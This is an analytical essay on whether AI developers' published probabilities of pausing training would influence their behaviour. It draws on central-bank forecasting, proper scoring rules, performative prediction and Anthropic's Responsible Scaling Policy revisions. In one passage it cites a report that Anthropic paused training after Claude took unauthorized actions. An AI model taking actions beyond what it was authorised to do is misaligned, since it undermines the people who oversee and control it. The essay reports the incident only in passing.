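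In practice, a Delphic forecast may still constrain the bank a little. A bank that wants a reputation for accuracy could set a rate close to its forecast even when a different rate would suit the economy better. Mirkov and Natvik (2016), in *Announcements of Interest Rate Forecasts*, tested whether the central banks of New Zealand and Norway did this.

It isn't enough to check whether the banks set the rates they had forecast. A bank that predicted the economy correctly would set the forecast rate even if it had forgotten making the forecast. Mirkov and Natvik therefore worked out how a bank would set rates if it disliked departing from its forecasts. A simplified version shows the idea. Let *r* be the rate the bank sets, *r*\* the rate that current conditions call for, and *f* the rate it forecast earlier. The bank chooses *r* to make the following sum as small as possible:

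(*r* − *r*\*)² + *λ*(*r* − *f*)²

where *λ* measures how much it cares about matching its forecast. The best choice is

*r* = (*r*\* + *λf*) ÷ (1 + *λ*)

Suppose a bank forecast a 3% interest rate, but inflation rises unexpectedly and conditions call for 4%. A bank that doesn't care about its forecast (*λ* = 0) sets 4%, while a bank with *λ* = 1/3 sets 3.75%. Had the economy developed as expected, both would have set 3%, so only a surprise can reveal whether a bank is sticking to its forecast.

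Mirkov and Natvik found that the two banks' past forecasts helped to explain the banks' decisions, even after controlling for the conditions that usually explain interest rates. In a 2013 version of the paper, they concluded that policymakers "appear to be constrained" by the forecasts they had announced most recently.

This is good but not conclusive evidence that a forecast can influence the forecaster without any promise. Central bankers know things about the economy that no simple rule includes. If that knowledge shaped both the forecast and the later decision, the forecast would seem to constrain the bank even if it had no effect.

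A developer would probably feel less pressure to follow its published figure than these central banks do. The banks have published forecasts for decades and have a record to protect, which no AI developer has yet. A bank can also compromise with a small change, such as setting its rate at 3.75% instead of 4%. A developer could compromise by halting a smaller part of its work, but it would lose far more by stopping a large training run than a central bank loses by moving its rate a quarter of a percentage point.

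### Why 40% binds less than a promise

If Developer A announces a 40% chance of pausing and doesn't pause, its forecast wasn't clearly wrong, unlike that of a central bank that forecasts an interest rate of 3% and then sets it at 4%.

Forecasters often score a probability by its squared error, with lower scores being better. They count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, subtract the stated probability, and square the result.

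| Announced chance of a pause | Penalty if A doesn't pause | Penalty if A pauses | Extra penalty for not pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | −0.90 |
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.20 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| 100% (a promise) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If forecasts are scored by squared error and no pause follows, a developer that announced a 40% chance of pausing takes a penalty of 0.16, and one that announced 90% takes 0.81. For an announced probability *q*, the extra penalty for not pausing is *q*² − (1 − *q*)², or 2*q* − 1, which is negative for any figure below 50%. A developer that cared only about looking accurate would therefore have a small reason not to pause after announcing 40%. Few outsiders would criticise it for pausing anyway, but a manager who opposed a halt could point out that the company had always thought it would probably carry on.

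Observers could learn more from repeated figures. If Developer A announced a 40% chance of pausing each year and its forecasts were accurate, it would still go five years without a pause about 8% of the time, and ten years about 0.6% of the time. It would therefore take most of a decade to show that A was exaggerating. Exaggeration would be detectable much sooner if a developer announced 90% each year, because an accurate forecaster would go two years without a pause only 1% of the time.

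Outsiders could judge a developer's forecasts sooner if it published separate chances of halting a training run, delaying a release, and stopping internal use of a model, because they could then check several forecasts each year. Forecasting a pause more often wouldn't speed this up. A 40% chance over a year is the same as about 12% in each quarter, so four quarters without a pause are no more surprising than one year without one.

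A developer's average Brier score, the mean squared gap between its announced probability and what happened, can mislead outsiders. A developer that always announces 40% and never pauses scores 0.16 every year. One that announces 40% and pauses in 40% of years averages 0.24, which is worse, because its outcomes are harder to predict. Outsiders should compare how often the developer pauses with how often it said it would.

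Anthropic has a very small record of this kind. In February 2026 it set itself a goal to meet by January 1, 2027, and said it had "moderate confidence" of succeeding. The goal was to find ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached the goal on October 6. One success is consistent with almost any meaning of "moderate", and Anthropic judged the result itself. The goal also differs from a pause because it was to build something useful, while a pause requires a company to give something up.

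### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies. The RSP defined AI Safety Levels with increasingly strict safeguards against misuse and theft. A model capable of helping people make biological weapons, for example, would need the safeguards of a higher level. Anthropic wrote that by following this scheme it would "commit to pause the scaling" of its models, or hold back their release, if its safeguards fell behind (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

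Anthropic promised to stop if its safeguards weren't ready, but didn't estimate how likely that was. It also left itself a way to avoid stopping, which it broadened over time.

| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | The way out |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Whenever its safeguards fell behind its models | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a catastrophe |
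| 2.0 (October 2024) | Whenever it lacked adequate safeguards | A rival passing a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | For the most capable models, if it has a clear lead or all relevant rivals can show strong safeguards | Neither condition holds |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | As in 3.0, and possibly in other cases | Pausing in other cases is optional |

If Anthropic used the exception in version 2.0, the company would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

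Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved the strictest safeguards into the second category. Anthropic still promised to delay development in two situations, but both will be rare. One requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and Amodei has written that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The other requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor's safeguards, and Anthropic warned that it would often lack the information to tell whether such conditions applied.

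Five weeks later Anthropic clarified that it might pause in other situations too. In version 3.4, from July 2026, it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Anthropic's policy page still listed that version as the latest on December 2. "Strongly consider" is closer to an announced likelihood than to a pledge, and it could describe almost any probability.

### Why the company dropped the pledge

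Anthropic's main argument was that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace of development, a point it would make again in June. It also expected to lose its ability to do useful safety research if that happened. The company said this situation hadn't yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic had also found it hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold, which makes a promise to stop there less effective. Its announcement of version 3.0 (2026) gives biological weapons as an example. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also had ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

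Some of the safeguards might also have been impossible for a single company to put in place. RAND, a research organisation, had judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. A company that promised to wait for such security could wait years. Anthropic could have technically kept its pledge by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it said this would undermine the policy's purpose.

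Williams and Freund discuss another drawback of the pledge in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. The company had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could force a pause. The pressure to act consistently with a pledge can therefore distort what a developer tells the public about danger. If Developer A promised to halt at the first serious warning sign, its leaders would be more tempted to decide that a sign wasn't serious.

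### A broken promise or a better policy?

People who disliked the change often thought Anthropic was right to make it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called the old RSP "obviously unworkable" and thought the company should abandon it, but he also thought people should hold Anthropic to account for breaking a promise. He said its employees had told him more than a dozen times that the company had bound itself in advance through the RSP.

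Anthropic's Evan Hubinger once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear", and that anyone who doubted this hadn't read the policy. After the change, he said he had meant only that the company had stated clear lines, not that it would never move them. Drake Thomas, another employee, thought critics were taking the original exchange out of context. But he agreed that Anthropic and many of its staff, including himself, had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and called this poor judgement.

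Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher at Cambridge, asked what Anthropic had gained from that impression. He argued that the company and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and make the case for voluntary measures at a time when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas accepted that the RSP had played some part in recruitment but disputed the point about regulation. He thought the aim had been to show that such commitments worked so that governments could write them into law.

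Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought a company that couldn't meet its own standards could pause and fall behind, use its exception and argue that its models added little risk, or drop the pledge and explain why. They preferred the last option, partly because Anthropic had also promised to publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally. They noted that the company would still largely be assessing its own work.

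Chris Painter of METR also liked the new reports, but worried that losing a clear tripwire could let danger rise gradually without setting off an alarm. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn".

### What the reversal cost

The clearest effect was a loss of trust among people who follow Anthropic closely. Mowshowitz concluded that the company now offered only statements of intent, and objected to its staff using the word "committed" about the new policy. A commenter on his post no longer took the company's statements at face value. The story also reached readers well beyond specialists, with PC Gamer, a video-game magazine, reporting that Anthropic had ditched its defining safety promise.

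Evidence that the change lost Anthropic money or power is harder to find. The company filed to go public a few months later, and in November its shares rose on the day it announced a new delay. No regulator is known to have punished it for the change.

Research on audience costs may explain why the penalty was mild. Snyder and Borghard found that audiences care more about the substance of a policy than about consistency, and several of Anthropic's sharpest critics agreed with the substance. Tomz found that leaders lose more public approval when they back down after escalating further. Anthropic withdrew its pledge before a model had clearly reached the levels where a pause would have been hardest to avoid, and even Mowshowitz gave it credit for announcing the withdrawal in advance. A developer that withdrew its pledge on the day a model reached those levels would probably face a much harsher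 penalty.

The change may also harm people outside Anthropic. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more about their risks. Fewer people may also believe Anthropic's next promise. When Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the company would stop if it came to think AI couldn't be built safely, his readers already knew that it had weakened a more detailed version of that commitment.

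### Did the pledge change what Anthropic did?

Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) made it build stronger safeguards. To meet the policy's third safety level, it developed classifiers that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched on that level's protections in May 2025, though it wasn't certain that its models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic might have built some of these safeguards anyway, to protect its reputation or its customers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the RSP's publication.

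There is less reason to think that the pledge ever came close to stopping a training run. Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the pledge would at some point force Anthropic to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 it was at about 0%. Anthropic had already withdrawn the pledge by then, so that price is weak evidence about the earlier years. But the company never announced a pause under the pledge in the two and a half years it was in force.

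In the same month that Anthropic switched on the third level's protections, it decided that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The company explained that insiders weren't important to the dangers this level was meant to address. That may be correct, but the change also made the standard easier to meet. The record fits the earlier example in which a pledge changes only close decisions. The RSP seems to have persuaded Anthropic to adopt safeguards it could afford, and the company dropped the part that might have become very expensive.

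Anthropic's known training pauses all came after it dropped the pledge. During the pause it disclosed around the start of September 2026, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its previous work.

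The delay that began in November looks even more like the old RSP. According to Amodei, whom StanislavKrym quotes, Anthropic put off training because it did not yet meet its own standard of alignment and security. The original pledge would have required much the same thing, but this time Anthropic had no obligation to delay.

The summer's incidents, pressure from staff and politicians, and the leaders' judgement may therefore matter more than the wording of a policy. Years of working under the RSP may also have made Anthropic more ready to stop, by giving it staff and procedures for deciding when its safeguards weren't good enough. The two explanations are hard to separate with only one company to study.

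The 2026 pauses also required much less of Anthropic than the old pledge could have. They lasted weeks, while the pledge had no time limit and might have kept the company waiting for years. In April Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong about Anthropic if it paused for an extended period even though doing so seriously hurt it, but six weeks of pausing is a weak test of whether it would. Anthropic would be doing what it promised in 2023 if it were still unsatisfied with its safeguards in January and kept waiting while its rivals trained.

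## Does the announcement change the true probability of a pause?

Suppose Developer A's leaders publish an honest estimate that they have a 40% chance of pausing within the year. Rivals revise their plans, a bill stalls or advances in Congress, a few engineers look for other jobs, and the managers who will decide whether to pause remember the number. These reactions may change the true chance to 35% or 20%, making the published estimate wrong even though it was right when A wrote it.

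Call the published figure *q*, and the true probability after everyone has reacted *p*. The response function *F* gives the *p* that follows from each *q*:

*p* = *F*(*q*)

If nobody reacted, *F* would be flat, because the chance of a pause would be the same whatever A published. If *F* slopes upwards, publishing a higher figure makes a pause more likely, and if it slopes downwards, less likely. The published figure *q* is accurate only if it equals the resulting probability, *F*(*q*), which makes it a fixed point of *F*. Nobody has measured *F* for an AI developer, so we can only reason about its shape from how each audience is likely to react.

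### How each audience moves the probability

| Who reacts to a higher figure | How this could make a pause more likely | How this could make a pause less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | They slow down too, so A loses less ground by pausing | They speed up, so A loses more |
| Regulators | They take alarm and pass a law that also slows A's rivals | They relax and drop a bill that A was trying to head off |
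| Staff | Supporters of a pause join and report warning signs | Engineers who would lose money prepare to leave |
| A's own leaders | They want to act as they said they probably would | They do so below 50% too, where A said it probably wouldn't pause |

A rival's reaction matters only if it changes A's own choice. A rival with stag-hunt payoffs slows when it expects A to slow, so A loses less by pausing. A rival with chicken payoffs speeds up instead. If A will slow only alongside others, it then gives up on the pause, which makes its forecast self-defeating. But if A would rather fall behind than join an all-out race, it pauses anyway. A rival in a prisoner's dilemma races whatever A publishes, so it doesn't affect the slope.

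A high figure is more likely to reassure regulators than to alarm them if A has backed it with sacrifices. Through its effect on regulators, a more credible announcement could therefore make a pause less likely.

Staff can make a pause more likely in some ways and less likely in others, and their net effect probably depends on how easily the engineers A most needs could move to a rival.

Unlike the others, consistency pressure works against a pause when the announced figure is below 50% and in favour of one when it is above, as we saw with the squared-error penalties. It therefore makes *F* slope upwards everywhere, even where it lowers the chance of a pause compared with announcing nothing.

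Staying silent also has effects, because people who hear no figure guess one. If they would have guessed 20%, publishing 20% leaves their estimate unchanged, and publishing 10% lowers it.

The slope of *F* combines these effects. Suppose that raising the figure by 10 points makes a pause 3 points more likely because of rivals, 1 point because of staff and 3 points because of consistency pressure, but 2 points less likely because of regulators. The true probability rises by 5 points, so the slope is 0.5. If rivals instead speed up and make a pause 7 points less likely, the true probability falls by 5 points and the slope is −0.5.

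### Self-reinforcing and self-defeating figures

Take the upward slope first, with an invented starting point of 15%:

*F*(*q*) = 0.15 + 0.5*q*

The accurate figure is 30%, because 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.30. If A publishes 40%, the true chance becomes 35%. A's figure is 10 points above 30% but only 5 points above the true chance, because publishing 40% instead of 30% raises the true chance by 5 points.

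If A noticed this and published 35%, the true chance would fall to 32.5%. Publishing 32.5% would lower it to about 31%, and further updates would bring A ever closer to 30%. (This assumes that people react only to the latest figure and forget the earlier ones.)

With the downward slope, let

*F*(*q*) = 0.40 − 0.5*q*

The accurate figure is now about 27%. If A publishes 40%, rivals speed up, A becomes more reluctant to stop, and the true chance falls to 20%. A's figure is then 20 points too high, although it was only 13 points above the accurate figure. If A updates its figure to 20%, the true chance rises to 30%, and if A then publishes 30%, the true chance falls to 25%. Further updates would alternate above and below 27%, getting closer each time.

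Outsiders would see A as fairly reliable in the first case and dishonest in the second, even if it had reached 40% by the same honest method both times. They would also see the zigzag as indecision. If the slope were steeper than −1, each correction would overshoot by more than the last, and A would never reach the accurate figure by updating.

### Several accurate figures

*F* need not be a straight line. Suppose A has several rivals with stag-hunt payoffs. None slows if A's figure is 30% or lower, more and more slow as it rises from 30% to 50%, and all slow above that. A is much more willing to pause when its rivals slow. Suppose the true chance of a pause is 10% for any figure up to 30%, rises in a straight line to 60% as the figure reaches 50%, and stays at 60% above that.

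There are now three figures A could publish that would be accurate. If A publishes 10%, no rival slows and the chance of a pause is 10%. If it publishes 60%, every rival slows and the chance is 60%. The third figure is about 43%, where the rising part of the line, *F*(*q*) = 2.5*q* − 0.65, equals *q*.

The 43% figure is unstable, as A would discover if it published a slightly different one and kept updating.

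| A first publishes | True chance that results | True chance after each update |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 40% | 35%, then 22.5%, then 10%, where it stays |
| 43⅓% | 43⅓% | No change |
| 44% | 45% | 47.5%, then 54%, then 60%, where it stays |

On this part of the line, a one-point error in the announced figure moves the true probability by 2.5 points, so each update makes the error bigger. In the self-reinforcing case, where the slope was 0.5, each update halved the error. A company that rounded 43⅓% to 43% and kept updating would eventually end up at 10%.

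The difference between 42% and 44% is far smaller than the margin of error in any estimate of such a probability. If the real *F* has a steep part like this, small accidents of wording or timing could determine whether rivals slow down together or race.

### When an accurate figure exists

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people who hear a forecast can act in ways that make it false. Grunberg and Modigliani answered this objection in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). Herbert Simon also answered it that year, in a paper on whether opinion polls change the elections they predict.

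Both papers relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which a graph can illustrate for a single probability. On a square graph of *F*, the published figure runs along the bottom and the true probability up the side. A published figure is accurate where *F* meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A probability can't be below 0%, so *F* starts on or above the diagonal, and it can't be above 100%, so *F* ends on or below it. If *F* is continuous, meaning you can draw it without lifting the pen, it has to touch the diagonal somewhere, so at least one accurate figure exists.

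If the true probability of a pause jumps when the published figure crosses some threshold, there may be no accurate figure for developer A to publish. Suppose Congress will drop a bill as soon as A's figure reaches 40%, and A is much less likely to pause once the bill is gone. If the true chance is 60% when A publishes anything below 40%, and 20% when it publishes 40% or more, any figure A publishes will be wrong.

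Such a sharp jump is unlikely, because A wouldn't know exactly which figure would satisfy Congress. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 30% to 50%, A's estimate of the true chance should fall gradually from 60% to 20% as the published figure rises from 30% to 50%. The two are equal at 40%.

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) showed that even without continuity, a forecaster can be right on average by choosing figures partly at random. If Congress's threshold were exactly 40%, A could toss a coin to decide between publishing 39% and 41%. It would publish 40% on average and pause 40% of the time, though each figure would be badly wrong by itself. But the method has to learn from many repetitions of the same forecast, and a developer makes very few decisions about pausing. People would also probably stop listening if they learned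 that the developer chose its figures by tossing a coin.

A can know that an accurate figure exists without knowing what it is. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. In the self-reinforcing case, the accurate figure was 30% if people believed it completely. Suppose instead that people would guess 20% without an announcement, and that they move only a fifth of the way from that guess towards whatever figure A publishes. The accurate figure is then about 26%, and if A publishes 40%, the true chance is only 27%.

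Jordan (1980) also narrowed the 1954 result in *On the predictability of economic events*. He found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. A developer's figure would draw on a wide range of private data, such as test results, incidents and finances, so a correct public figure may not exist, despite the simple proof.

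Palacio-Vera's own model contains "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, as in a stag hunt, and "hermits", who do the opposite, as in chicken. With enough hermits, an accurate public forecast is possible whenever an accurate private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people will believe it. With only trackers, expectations are self-fulfilling, and a forecast's accuracy depends mainly on whether people believe the forecaster. The model assumes a very large number of people, none of whom can affect the outcome alone, so it fits voters or bank customers better than a handful of AI companies. But it suggests that a developer facing stag-hunt rivals should worry more about its credibility than about its forecasting skill.

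### Why rewarding accuracy can backfire

A board might try to keep A honest by paying its forecasters according to the squared-error penalty described earlier. This works for weather forecasters because their reports can't affect the weather. They get the lowest expected penalty by reporting exactly what they believe. Statisticians call a scoring method with this property a proper scoring rule.

It can fail when the forecast affects the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule there are situations in which the best-scoring forecast is inaccurate, even though exactly one accurate forecast exists. The reason is visible in the expected penalty for publishing *q*:

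expected penalty = (*q* − *F*(*q*))² + *F*(*q*) × (1 − *F*(*q*))

The first part measures how inaccurate the figure is. The second measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it is largest when the true chance is 50%. A weather forecaster can reduce only the first part, but Developer A can also reduce the second by publishing a figure that makes its own behaviour more predictable.

| Case | Accurate figure | Penalty | Best-scoring figure | True chance that results | Penalty |
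|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing | 30% | 0.210 | 0% | 15% | 0.150 |
| Self-defeating | 27% | 0.196 | 32.5% | 24% | 0.189 |
| Several accurate figures | 10%, 43% or 60% | 0.090, 0.246 or 0.240 | 10% | 10% | 0.090 |

In the self-reinforcing case, A's forecasters would earn the most by announcing that A will never pause. The announcement would be false, because A would still pause 15% of the time, but it would make pauses rarer and so make it easier to predict whether A will pause. In the self-defeating case, they would overstate the probability of a pause for the same reason.

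In the case with several accurate figures, the best-scoring one happens to be accurate because *F* is flat around 10%. Announcing a slightly different figure wouldn't change the probability of a pause, so A has nothing to gain by doing it. But Oesterheld and colleagues showed that, under fairly mild assumptions, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is almost never accurate. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

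They also looked for better scoring rules. When there are only two possible outcomes, such as pause or no pause, and the forecast has limited influence, they could design rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as they liked. But these rules make the rewards extremely uneven. A forecaster might gain millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another. With three or more outcomes, such as no pause, a short pause and a long pause, no rule can guarantee such closeness.

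Developer A could get a perfect score even more simply by publishing 0% and then refusing to pause whatever happened. The model leaves this out because its forecaster can influence events only by forecasting. Paying a company for accurate forecasts of its own decisions therefore rewards it for sticking to its forecast, even when a serious warning sign calls for a pause.

Rewarding people who can't sway the result much would be safer. Oesterheld and colleagues found that prices in a prediction market are close to fixed points if each trader has little weight. Schitter and Abriola (2025) used game theory to study how far traders' best forecasts can stray from the truth when the market itself influences the event. An internal market like the one suggested for warning staff might therefore give a more honest figure than A's leaders would, if no trader controlled the decision.

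### Choosing a figure and choosing an outcome

When either 10% or 60% would be accurate if published, a developer can't choose between them on honesty alone. If it publishes 10%, its rivals race and it will probably keep training. If it publishes 60%, they slow down and it will probably pause. Someone who checked only for accuracy would find nothing wrong with either figure.

Oesterheld and colleagues give a similar example, in which a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run. Readers who see a high probability withdraw their money, so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. Few people would think the newspaper did well to publish 90% when 10% would also have been accurate.

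According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2025), a forecaster can improve a forecast that influences events by learning more about the world or by steering the world towards the forecast. Perdomo shows why accuracy alone is a poor goal for such forecasts. A forecast can match the outcomes perfectly on average and still explain none of the variation in them, even when a different forecast would have made events far more predictable.

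Predictability is also the wrong goal for a pause. The squared-error penalty is lower on average for a 10% chance of pausing than for a 60% chance, but only because an event with a 10% chance is easier to predict. A developer that thought a joint slowdown would prevent a disaster should prefer the 60% chance, even though its forecasts would score worse.

The developer may not have that choice if people doubt its announcements. Suppose rivals would have guessed 20% and move only halfway from that guess to the figure A announces. If A announces 60%, they believe 40%, and the true chance of a pause is 35%. Even if A announced 100%, they would believe 60%, and the true chance would be only 60%. Announcements of 43% and 60% are no longer accurate, and only 10% still is. A developer with a poor reputation could therefore be stuck with a low likelihood of pausing, even if it and its rivals would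 both prefer a higher one.

### What happens when people predict their own behaviour

Psychologists have tested whether asking people about an action beforehand makes them more likely to do it, which is one small part of the response function. In 1980 Steven Sherman asked some people to predict whether they would do various things, and didn't ask others. According to *The question-behaviour effect* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues, 2016), 31% of those who made a prediction later reported doing something socially desirable, compared with 4% of the others. For undesirable behaviour the figures were 40% and 68%.

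Later reviews found much smaller effects. Wilding and colleagues combined 94 tests of whether asking any sort of question changes behaviour. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests of questions about people's intentions or predictions. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomised trials. These reviews overlap, so their results aren't independent.

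All three report effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small. The figures in brackets use a standard conversion to show how each effect would change the share of people doing something that 40% would do anyway.

| Review | Average effect | Effect after a stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues | 0.24 (40% becomes 51%) | 0.15 (47%), allowing for missing studies |
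| Wilding and colleagues | 0.14 (46%) | 0.08 (44%), allowing for missing studies |
| Miles and colleagues | 0.06 (43%) | −0.02 (39%), in preregistered trials only |

Each review found signs of publication bias. Small studies with large effects were more common than they should have been, which suggests that small studies with weak results went unpublished. Wood and colleagues estimated that 18 such studies were missing, and Wilding and colleagues estimated 20.

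The preregistered trials cast the most doubt on the effect. Their researchers recorded what they would measure before they began, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards. There were only six of these trials, but they included more than 59,000 people and found no effect on average. The other 37 trials found an average effect of 0.09. But Miles and colleagues found an effect of 0.07 in the 22 trials they judged least prone to bias, so they concluded that the effect is probably real but small and inconsistent.

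Wood and colleagues' more detailed results suggest that any effect on a pause would be weaker still. Asking people to predict their behaviour had an average effect of 0.29, compared with 0.12 for asking about their intentions, so a forecast may influence behaviour more than a stated intention. But the effect was smaller for difficult behaviour, after longer delays, outside the laboratory and among people who weren't students. All four conditions apply to halting a frontier training run months after announcing the likelihood of a pause.

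Applying the experiments to companies raises deeper problems. The participants answered privately and then decided alone whether to floss, vote or give blood, with no rivals reacting to their answers. A company's leaders decide together, take advice, and can replace the person who made the forecast. The experiments also compare people who answered a question with people who didn't, rather than people who said 40% with similar people who said 80%, so even a large effect wouldn't show the slope of *F*.

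A published figure could also have a stronger effect than a private answer, because outsiders can hold the company to it. Central banks that publish forecasts of their own interest rates are therefore a closer comparison, and their forecasts seem to constrain them a little. The psychological experiments are mainly a reason not to assume that a developer will become much more likely to pause just because it has thought about the question and written down a number.

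### Why the events of 2026 don't reveal the effect

The developers talked more about pausing in 2026 than ever before, and they also paused more. Security incidents prompted both, so we cannot conclude that the talk led to the pauses.

A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose we observe AI companies for 1,000 company-months, 200 of which contain a serious incident. After an incident, a company talks publicly about pausing 80% of the time and pauses 50% of the time. In a quiet month, those figures are 10% and 2.5%. Suppose also that talking about a pause has no effect on whether the company pauses.

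| | Months with talk of pausing | Pauses | Months without such talk | Pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 160 | 80 (50%) | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| No incident | 80 | 2 (2.5%) | 720 | 18 (2.5%) |
| All months | 240 | 82 (34%) | 760 | 38 (5%) |

The rows above the bottom one show that talking about a pause made no difference to its likelihood. The bottom row, taken alone, would wrongly suggest that talking made a pause seven times as likely, because companies pause in 34% of the months in which they talk about it and only 5% of the others.

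With enough real data, we could make the same comparison between companies that had suffered similar incidents. But the record contains only six steps by two companies, and incidents prompted the first three. We also can't use those three pauses to test the effect of an announcement, because the companies explained each one only after deciding on it. The explanations could have affected later decisions, but by then there had been new incidents.

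Companies also choose when to speak. A developer that has privately become more willing to pause is more likely to say so, and more likely to pause, even if nobody reacts to what it says. Comparing similar incidents wouldn't separate the effect of the announcement from the effect of this change of mind, because outsiders can't see the change.

### Whether Anthropic's November delay helps

Anthropic's delay in pre-training its next model looks like a better case. It came two months after Amodei called for slower progress, and in the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei said the delay was not caused by an incident or even a credible concern about one.

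The delay shows that a developer can hold back without a new emergency, so incidents can't explain every pause. It is much weaker evidence that the September essay changed Anthropic's behaviour. The essay gave no estimate of how likely Anthropic was to pause, so there is no *q* to compare with the result.

Even without a new incident, the summer's events could have persuaded the company's leaders both to write about slowing down and to raise their standard for the next model. In that case, they would have delayed the model even if Amodei had published nothing.

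Staff pressure or commercial reasons could also explain the delay. If it was the delay disclosed in the October prospectus, Anthropic decided on it within about six weeks of the essay, which left less time for rivals, regulators and staff to change the company's mind. The essay could still have led to the delay through consistency pressure, because a company whose chief executive has just called for restraint would look bad if it rushed ahead with weak security.

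On November 30, Amodei disclosed the delay in the same essay in which he called pausing "infeasible and undesirable". Anyone who treated that phrase as a low announced likelihood, and the delay as a pause, would conclude that low announced likelihoods go with pauses. Because there is only one company and one delay to compare, the conclusion depends on how "announced likelihood" and "pause" are defined.

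### Data that could identify the effect

The cleanest test would be to randomize which estimates are published. Each quarter, several developers would estimate their chance of pausing in the next three months and give the estimate to an independent auditor, who would toss a coin to decide whether to publish it or keep it sealed. Because the choice was random, outsiders could infer nothing about a developer's intentions from its silence. Researchers could compare how often developers paused after published and sealed estimates of the same size. Any difference beyond chance would be the effect of publication.

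An experiment that randomly publishes some estimates and seals others would be difficult mainly because pauses are rare. Even if publication halved a developer's quarterly chance of pausing from 12% to 6%, researchers would need about 350 published and 350 sealed estimates to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Five developers, each producing one estimate a quarter, would take 35 years to supply them. Developers might also refuse to let chance determine what their investors and rivals learn.

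Researchers could get results sooner by studying more frequent events, such as delayed releases. They could also measure the steps between an announcement and a pause. Rivals' use of computing power, resignations and job applications, and changes to draft bills would show whether each audience reacts in the expected direction, even if no developer paused during the study.

Fixed publication dates would stop A from timing an announcement in response to an incident, although a recent incident would still affect the figure. Outside forecasters could estimate the chance of a pause just before and just after each publication. Any change in their estimates would reflect both what they had learned about A's intentions and how they expected others to react. The sealed estimate would help to separate the two, because it records what A believed before anyone reacted.

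A regulator could create a comparison without randomly choosing which developers must provide figures. If it required them only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, researchers could compare those just above the threshold with those just below it, but very few frontier developers are close to it. Phasing in the requirement, with some large developers starting a year before others, would give a more useful comparison if the order were unrelated to their attitudes to pausing.

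Records of pause decisions may be the most practical source of evidence. After each serious incident, an embedded evaluator could note what the company had announced, what its leaders considered doing, whether anyone cited the announcement, and what they decided. The records would need to include incidents after which training continued, because companies have less reason to publicise those. Leaders who know that an evaluator is listening might mention the announced probability for show. But a few dozen such records, collected in the same way at several companies, would show whether anyone mentions the published figures at all when deciding whether to stop a training run.
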